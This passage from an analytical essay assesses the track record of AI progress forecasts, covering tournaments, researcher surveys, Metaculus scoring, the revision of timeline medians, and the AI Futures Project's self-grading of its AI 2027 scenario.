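If these figures are the chances forecasters gave to progress at least that fast, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in a thousand times, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about once in 25. But the questions were not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes. If that improvement explains them fully, they count as one outcome, to which the superforecasters gave a chance of about one in ten and the experts about one in four.

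All four errors were in the same direction, so the medians were probably too pessimistic about AI progress. The tournament report does not give how often outcomes fell within participants' intervals, so it is unclear whether those intervals were also too narrow. Either earlier medians or wider distributions would have put more probability on what happened.

The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their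 better record on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about their own fields.

Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is enough to move from the middle of the field to ahead of 84% of it if scores are roughly normal. But the median forecast did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and individual participants did worse than an algorithm that predicted no change.

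The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. These comparisons cover every subject, so they don't show how well trend extrapolation did on AI alone. Even so, pooled AI forecasts should have to beat trend extrapolation before they count as evidence of much foresight.

The correlations between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. Accuracy over three years may be unrelated to judgement over a century, but the test is also weak. Scores on 38 questions depend a good deal on luck, which makes any real correlation look smaller. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

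An earlier experiment had similar results. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts of benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues report that the superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. The experiment is only partly independent of the tournament, because both included the MATH benchmark.

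### Early results from LEAP

Two questions from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated panel survey, suggest that experts were still underestimating AI's benchmark scores in late 2025 and 2026. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers answers collected between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

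The Institute concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. A reader objected that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 corresponds to about two, so they were off by three problems. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. The site also changes its problems over time, while the question counts the best score on any set. The best score from several short tests tends to overstate ability because it is partly luck. A careful forecaster would have allowed for this, so the forecast was still a miss, but a smaller one than the five-year gap suggests.

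The second question was about the *task horizon* measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's task horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

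The question asks for the longest horizon achieved in 2026, so the final figure can't be lower than the current record. The public's median is therefore already too low. The experts expected the horizon to slightly more than double in just over eight months, but it roughly doubled in under three weeks. Their median could still prove right, but only if the record hardly rises for the rest of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only medians for this question, so the result tests where the panel's forecasts were centred but not how wide they were.

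The AI Digest respondents didn't share this pessimism about benchmarks. Their median forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench Verified and close on the other two. The difference may be because they were unusually optimistic about AI. They also answered two years after the tournament, after seeing how fast language models could improve. That fits the case for sequential learning, but the two groups were different people, so the comparison can't show that anyone learned.

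### The researchers of 2016 and 2022

Surveys of AI researchers also have a track record. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, asked 352 researchers about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay and winning at StarCraft. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on its results, notes that many of these milestones were expected within a decade, and gives this as one reason to think that experts' reliability could be tested.

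One grader judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met by February 2023, while the researchers' median forecasts implied about nine. He gave those forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). To test for bias, he rescored them as if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, which gave 0.26, and then two thirds as long, which gave 0.29. Both scores were worse, so the researchers' dates were about right on average.

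The Brier score depends heavily on disputed rulings. It was 0.19 until readers persuaded the grader to change his rulings on two milestones. One was beating the best StarCraft players, since an AI had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. Counting a school essay by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which came out too late for his deadline, would have raised the score to 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. The forecasts are also hard to score because the survey asked when a well-funded laboratory could achieve each task within a year if it chose to, and nobody can observe what laboratories could have done but didn't try.

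The essayist Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* and also found no bias, with six milestones arriving early and six late. He was more impressed by the intervals, because only one milestone fell outside the range between the researchers' 10% and 90% dates. That range is an 80% interval, though he calls it a 90% one, so a single miss makes the forecasts look very well calibrated, or even makes their ranges look too wide.

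The test was too easy to show that the forecasters' ranges were wide enough. The 11 milestones that Alexander counted as met had 10% dates no more than five years after the survey, and most had 90% dates at least ten years after it. All but one were met between 2021 and 2023, so they could hardly have fallen outside the range. Of the milestones still unmet, only one had passed its 90% date and could therefore count as a late miss. This was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and it was missed perhaps only because no laboratory had seriously tried. Four more milestones that were unmet in early 2023, including laundry folding and telephone banking, had 90% dates in 2026, so grading them would better test the width of the ranges.

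AI Impacts asked about the same milestones again in summer 2022, and this time the forecasts were very poorly calibrated. Alexander counted nine milestones that had been met by the time he wrote, all earlier than the median forecast. Eight were met before their 10% date, the date by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance of being met. If the researchers were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would be met that early, even after all the 10% dates had passed.

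Some of the nine had been met before the survey began. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the researchers' median date for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved. That doesn't explain the five milestones that, by Alexander's grading, ChatGPT met three months after the survey. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. But one system met all five, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

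The timing of the two gradings also makes the first group look better and the second look worse than they should. Within a year of a survey, almost the only errors that can appear are milestones reached earlier than forecast, just as the only errors that can appear so far in the old predictions of human-level AI are dates that were too early. After six or seven years, most forecast intervals have begun but not ended. Even so, timing alone cannot explain why eight milestones arrived before their 10% dates. The researchers' medians were too late, and their intervals began too late to allow for how little they knew about the current state of their own field.

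Alexander suspects that the good result of 2016 was partly luck. If researchers tend to say, when asked, that moderately hard tasks are five to ten years away, their forecasts will look accurate when AI manages such tasks six years later and badly wrong when it manages them within months. Both gradings used the median answer on each milestone, so neither shows whether individual researchers were calibrated.

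### The Metaculus record

Metaculus has scored more AI questions than any of these exercises. In an analysis of the site's record, Metaculus staff scored two pooled forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 that asked for a quantity or date. The *Community Prediction* is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The *Metaculus Prediction* gives more weight to people with good records and then extremizes the result. For quantities and dates, the CRPS treats the allowed range as one unit long, so a single-number forecast that missed by a tenth of the range would score 0.1.

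| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Quantities and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The analysis responded to a claim, based on a smaller set of questions and a Brier score of 0.237, that the platform's AI forecasts were close to chance. On the full set, the Community Prediction's error was 17% below the baseline for yes-or-no questions and 44% below it for quantities. But the baseline for quantities spreads probability evenly over the whole range, so anyone who knows roughly where a number stands today should be able to beat it. A baseline that extended the past trend would have been a harder test.

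To see whether 0.207 was compatible with good calibration, the staff simulated outcomes as if the crowd's probabilities were exactly right. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207. The crowd's score was therefore slightly worse than expected, but bad luck could easily explain the difference. A moderately miscalibrated crowd could also have scored 0.207.

Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who compared Metaculus forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. The forecasts beat the formula by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 points on 1,373 questions of all kinds, so their advantage on AI was about 70% as large. This doesn't show that Metaculus forecasters understand AI less well than other subjects, because Metaculus may choose harder questions about AI.

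The clearest evidence of overprecision is in the forecasts of quantities, which most resemble a timeline forecast. In a comment on the analysis, one of its authors wrote that the Community Prediction was overconfident on the AI questions with the worst scores. Any forecaster will look overconfident on questions selected for their bad scores. But the author added that the platform's calibration chart for AI quantities also shows overconfidence, which is stronger evidence because the chart doesn't depend on that selection.

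Extremizing appears to have made the overconfidence worse. The Metaculus Prediction did better than the simpler median on yes-or-no questions. On quantities, it did slightly worse by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and clearly worse by the logarithmic score, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily. The Metaculus Prediction both extremizes and weights forecasters by their records, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of extremizing, but according to the author, extremizing worsened the overconfidence in the worst forecasts.

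## How timeline forecasts have been revised

When forecasters revise their forecasts before HLMI arrives, others can check the revisions. If a forecaster reasons well, her probability that HLMI will arrive by a fixed date should change only in certain ways. Most published forecasts are median dates, and the ways those should change are different.

### Revisions that should cancel out

Suppose a forecaster gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2046, but expects to say 60% a year from now. She should say 60% today. Her possible upward and downward revisions, weighted by how likely they are, should cancel out. Her probability can still change a lot, but nobody with the same information should be able to predict which way it will move on average.

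Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive the earlier test of squared revisions from this principle. They measure uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and zero at certainty. When a forecaster moves from $p$ to $p'$,

$$(p'-p)^2-\bigl[p(1-p)-p'(1-p')\bigr]=(2p-1)(p-p')$$

The left side is her squared revision minus the uncertainty it removed. On the right, $p-p'$ averages zero because her revisions don't tend up or down, so the left side also averages zero. Over any number of revisions, the expected sum of her squared revisions therefore equals the uncertainty she can expect to lose. If she starts at 50% and ends up certain, that sum is expected to be 0.25, whether the news comes all at once or in many small pieces.

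The rule also applies to periods that end before the outcome is known, so it is useful for AI timelines. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 70% reduces her uncertainty by 0.04, and moving there directly produces 0.04 of squared movement. If she goes to 90% first and then back to 70%, the total is 0.20. One such detour doesn't show that she made a mistake, because the rule concerns averages. If she makes them on many questions, she is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what she knew before. Too little movement suggests that she underreacts or clings to her first opinion.

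Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 events in the IARPA tournament. Squared movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty, and people who revised their forecasts a lot on one event tended to do so on others. Sports betting prices, which pool many people's judgements, moved only about 5% too much, and the excess nearly disappeared once they removed very rapid changes. This mildly supports pooled forecasts, although sports bettors get far more feedback than anyone forecasting HLMI.

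The test is weak when a forecaster has only one long-range question. Starting from 50%, a forecaster who updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 2.07 in total movement, and Augenblick and Rabin believe the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. Exceeding even the lower figure would take 33 revisions of 20 percentage points each. Too little movement on a single question can't count against a forecaster. If she gives HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2046 and lowers her forecast slightly each year it doesn't arrive, she may reach zero with a total movement of only about 0.01. She would have revised in the same direction every time without making a mistake.

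A forecaster can also be calibrated and still fail the test. In the earlier example, AI meets a yearly milestone with a chance of 0.7 in the fast world and 0.3 in the slow one. Suppose a forecaster considers only the latest result, and puts the chance of the fast world at 70% after a success and 30% after a miss. She is calibrated, because when she says 70%, she is in the fast world 70% of the time. But her forecast moves by 40 points whenever the result changes, which adds about 0.07 of squared movement a year without making her any more certain.

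Forecasts can also pass the test despite starting from a wrong probability. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations with 100 series of forecasts, the test caught a slight neglect of earlier evidence 70% of the time, but a wrong starting probability only 6% of the time, about the rate of false alarms. If AI researchers place HLMI twenty years too late but respond sensibly to news, their revisions may still pass.

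### Why a median can recede without error

Suppose HLMI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%, so that the median is always 20 years away. In 2026 a forecaster gives a median of 2046. If HLMI hasn't arrived a year later, she gives 2047, and she moves the date back another year for each year it doesn't arrive. She has made no error, although someone reading her old forecasts might accuse her of putting off the date to avoid being wrong.

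Her probability for a fixed date should stay the same on average, and it does. Over the first year, her probability of HLMI by 2046 has a 3.4% chance of rising to 100% and otherwise falls to 48.2%, so the average is still 50%.

The median doesn't balance in this way. There is a 96.6% chance that it moves one year later, and a 3.4% chance that HLMI arrives and the date turns out to be about 19.5 years earlier than the median. The average change is

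$$0.966\times1-0.034\times19.5\approx0.3\text{ years}$$

so the median of a perfect forecaster drifts about four months later each year. Her mean date, which is about 29 years away, doesn't drift, because arrival would bring it forward by much more. But even a series of mean dates can't be tested without knowing how uncertain she was. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the expected squared movement of a mean equals the expected fall in its variance. If the variance is unknown, almost any swing could be reasonable, because a tiny chance of an extremely late date can move the mean a long way.

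Most forecasters don't believe in a constant yearly chance, but a similar calculation works for other curves. If a forecaster gave probability $q$ to the year that has just passed without HLMI, and probability $f$ per year around her median, then with no other news her median moves later by about $q/(2f)$ years. The averaged curve from the 2023 survey of AI researchers gives about 2.5% to each of its first eight years and rises by perhaps 1 to 1.5 points a year around 2047. A year without HLMI or other news should therefore move its median about a year later. If the next survey had also given 2047, the respondents would in effect have come to expect faster progress.

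### The published series

The table shows forecasts that were made more than once. The HLMI dates are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. The LEAP figures are average expected levels on the *Technological Richter Scale*, Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The last series concerns *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

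| Forecast | Made | Value | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | 2016 | 2061 | – |
| | 2022 | 2060 | No |
| | October 2023 | 2047 | No |
| | December 2024 | 2042 | No |
| AI's impact by 2040, LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | 7.86 | – |
| | April–May 2026 | 8.06 | Yes |
| AI's impact by 2040, LEAP superforecasters | Summer 2025 | 7.50 | – |
| | April–May 2026 | 7.89 | Yes |
| Automated Coder, Daniel Kokotajlo | End of 2025 | Late 2029 | – |
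| | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Yes |

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in a little over a year. If a group believed HLMI had a constant yearly chance of arriving and saw no relevant news, its forecast would have moved from 2061 to about 2069 by the end of 2024. The latest date, 2042, is 19 years earlier than 2061 and about 27 years earlier than that group's forecast would have been.

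It is unclear how much of this shift comes from researchers changing their minds. Each round surveys a new sample, and AI Impacts widened its recruitment from two academic venues to six for 2023. The framing effect matters less for the trend if each round uses the two forms of the question in similar proportions. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so much of the shift was probably a real response to news, but no published figures show the same researchers revising their answers.

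All three changes in the series were towards earlier dates. This is a reason to expect another such change only if researchers are slow to respond to what they already know, in which case it would make sense to adopt the earlier date now. Three revisions are too few to establish that researchers are slow, particularly as they were responding to much of the same news in each round.

LEAP asked the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, so changes in who responded don't affect the comparison. The average answer rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, compared with 0.07 among the public. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

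Individual forecasts moved more than these small averages, in both directions. About 15% of the participants raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one, so the average squared movement was at least 0.26. Comparing this with the benchmark for a mean, which is the forecast's variance, gives some idea of whether it is large. In 2026 the experts' average forecast put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, which gives a variance of roughly 1.5, depending on how the other 30% is spread over the lower levels. Part of that variance is disagreement between people. If the panellists were about as uncertain in 2025, then in only nine months they made at least a sixth of the squared movement they should expect to make by 2040.

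That would be reasonable if those months had resolved a sixth of the uncertainty. But the people who moved down saw mostly the same news as those who moved up, and the scale is vague enough that some may have answered differently the second time without changing their minds. The Institute could check this by reporting how much each person's variance changed.

Metaculus's medians for general AI are also hard to interpret because the Community Prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts. The median can move because different people have submitted forecasts, even if nobody has changed their mind.

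### Forecasts before and after o3

The AI Digest survey was open when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, so the survey's question about FrontierMath shows how forecasts responded to the news. The best score before o3 was 2%, and OpenAI reported 24% for o3. Binksmith and colleagues note that this was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

The median forecast rose about 40 points, from about 30 points below the final score of 40.7% to about 10 above it, which Epoch AI calls slight over-updating. The person who wrote its analysis made a similar mistake in May 2025, expecting the score to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

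Some of the overshoot came from the starting figure. The 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's evaluations, in which o3's best score was about 18.7%. The later respondents expected a gain of roughly 27 points, which added to 18.7% gives about 45%. If they instead expected the score to roughly double, the lower starting figure would have led them to about 39%. The difference in measurement may therefore explain between half and all of the overshoot.

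The two medians also come from different respondents, so they can't show that any individual revised too far. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* finds that people underreact to strong evidence. This case doesn't fit that finding, because o3's score seemed to be strong evidence. But a single outcome can't settle whether the revision was too large, since the same revision would have looked too small if the final score had been 55%.

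### Keeping score on a scenario

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, provides the fullest public example of forecasters updating their AI timelines as new evidence arrives. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. It has since compared the scenario with events and revised its dates.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the first comparison of the scenario with actual progress, found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70–90%. It calculated that the Automated Coder milestone would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo adds that a 60% pace would mean early 2028.

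Part of the rise from 65% came from changes in the grading rather than from events. For the second grading, the group dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power and began to estimate public and internal speed-ups separately. It also left out the scenario's figure for the leading Chinese company's computing power because it had too little data.

One of the lowest scores was for *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers or researchers. The group now thinks uplift in early 2025 was lower than it had estimated. According to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, uplift in late 2025 was about where the group had thought it was early in the year, which arguably makes the grade too harsh. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders likewise attributed the low score mostly to a revised estimate of the level of uplift,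 not its rate of growth. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario.

A percentage of the predicted pace also can't measure the accuracy of predictions about whether something would happen at all. In the scenario, the Chinese government was consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group says it would probably have heard if this had happened. The largest error the group reports was in its prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The scenario is a single path without probabilities, so grading it gives little evidence about whether the group's intervals are wide enough.

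When the scenario came out, 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, but his median had moved to 2028. His co-author Eli Lifland had a median in the early 2030s. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the forecasts had moved back much further than either man's had. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the newspapers had compared the old mode with new medians and had treated results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view.

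Kokotajlo's actual forecast moved less. When the model came out, his median date for Automated Coder was late 2029. Three months later it was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again, and the group doesn't appear to have published another since.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of Automated Coder by mid-2028 fell from 50% to 35% and then returned to 50%. For the revision test, her total squared movement is 0.045, and she ends up no more certain than when she started. This much movement is well within what a good forecaster might do on one question, though she couldn't repeat it every few months for long.

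Some movement is also noise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* compared his dates with those of its two authors, then corrected himself after more careful thought and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error with variance $\sigma^2$ in each stated probability adds $2\sigma^2$ of movement per revision. If the typical error is five percentage points, it would add 0.10 to the movement of a quarterly forecast over five years, which is large compared with the 0.25 expected from a forecast that starts at 50%.

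### Three methods that agree

In August the group made three estimates of when Automated Coder would arrive, by extrapolating METR's task horizon, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue. The three dates were quite similar. Kokotajlo reasoned that the methods had given the same answer independently, so he could be slightly more confident than the model implied.

The simplest version of the uplift method shows how such a date comes about. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI currently doubles the speed of coding, that Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, and that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

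$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx21\text{ months}$$

and leads to about May 2028. The present speed-up is uncertain, however. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thinks these are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.1 instead of 2, the same calculation takes 38 months and leads to the autumn of 2029.

The growth rate is no more certain. It is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. But the first figure is a median from a group selected for heavy use of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from differences between the surveys. After an adjustment for one unusually capable model, the surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo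 uses five months, partly because he defers to the views of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

The three methods are not statistically independent. Each one determines only how much *effective compute*, a measure combining computing power and better algorithms, Automated Coder will need. The same model then turns that amount into a date, using the same assumptions about computing power, researchers and the effect of AI on research. The three trends also come from much the same companies and years. In a footnote to the update, the authors admit that they may have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's result before setting his. Kokotajlo's further check, the pace of AI 2027, reuses uplift and revenue.

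Suppose each method has a typical error of two years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of 1.2 years. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.7, it is 1.8 years, so using three methods hardly helps. The dates from two independent methods would typically differ by 2.8 years, compared with 1.5 years for two correlated methods. Correlated methods can therefore be expected to agree closely, so close agreement justifies less extra confidence than Kokotajlo's description suggests.

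His two colleagues adjusted the model in other directions. Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecasts for Automated Coder, a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were overconfident, so he reduced them to 60% and 80%. This moved about ten percentage points of probability from before 2030 to after 2035 and left the probability for the five years between almost unchanged. For January 2030, his forecast will have a better expected Brier score than the model's if the true chance is below 65%. The evidence on overprecision supports widening the distribution, but it can't show whether ten points is enough.

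Lifland moved his date later to allow for undiscovered flaws in the model. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly harder milestone; his own median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate and takes this as support for adjusting again, though by less because the group has tested the new model more thoroughly. But the milestone hasn't arrived, so he is comparing his old forecast with his current opinion, which is much weaker feedback than an outcome.

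Three people who saw the same results and used the same model thus reached different levels of confidence. Earlier differences between the authors also had little to do with data. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog guessed that, apart from the model's explicit parameters, Kokotajlo and Lifland differed most in their "pure vibes-level" sense of where progress in coding agents was heading.

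When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty, the AI Futures Project answered that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily rise if timelines lengthened, because probability would spread over more distant years. This agrees with Augenblick and Rabin's result for means, in which variance must fall on average but can rise in a particular case. A forecaster who becomes less certain after a year that lengthens their timeline may therefore be updating correctly.

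### As fast as technically feasible

In August the group also specified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without slowdowns from causes such as government intervention. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the authors had in practice assumed there would be none. Part of any difference between the April and August dates may therefore come from the new assumption.

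A reader who wants to know when Automated Coder will really arrive has to put the slowdowns back in. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and a 20% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 if one occurs. Halstead's 60% then becomes

$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.2=0.48$$

which moves his forecast from better than even to slightly worse.

The condition also makes the forecasts harder to score. If Automated Coder arrives by 2030, people will probably count the forecast as a success. If it doesn't, the forecaster can reply that development was slower than it could have been, and almost every period has some delay to cite. Suppose forecasters make 100 forecasts at 60% with the same condition, and 50 of the events happen. They were overconfident by ten percentage points. But if they excuse 25 of the 50 failures by citing a slowdown, their record becomes 50 out of 75, or 67%,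 and they look underconfident.

The group could avoid most of this by stating now which events would count as a slowdown and how likely it thinks they are. It could also publish a second, unconditional probability for each date, which anyone could score regardless of what governments or companies do.
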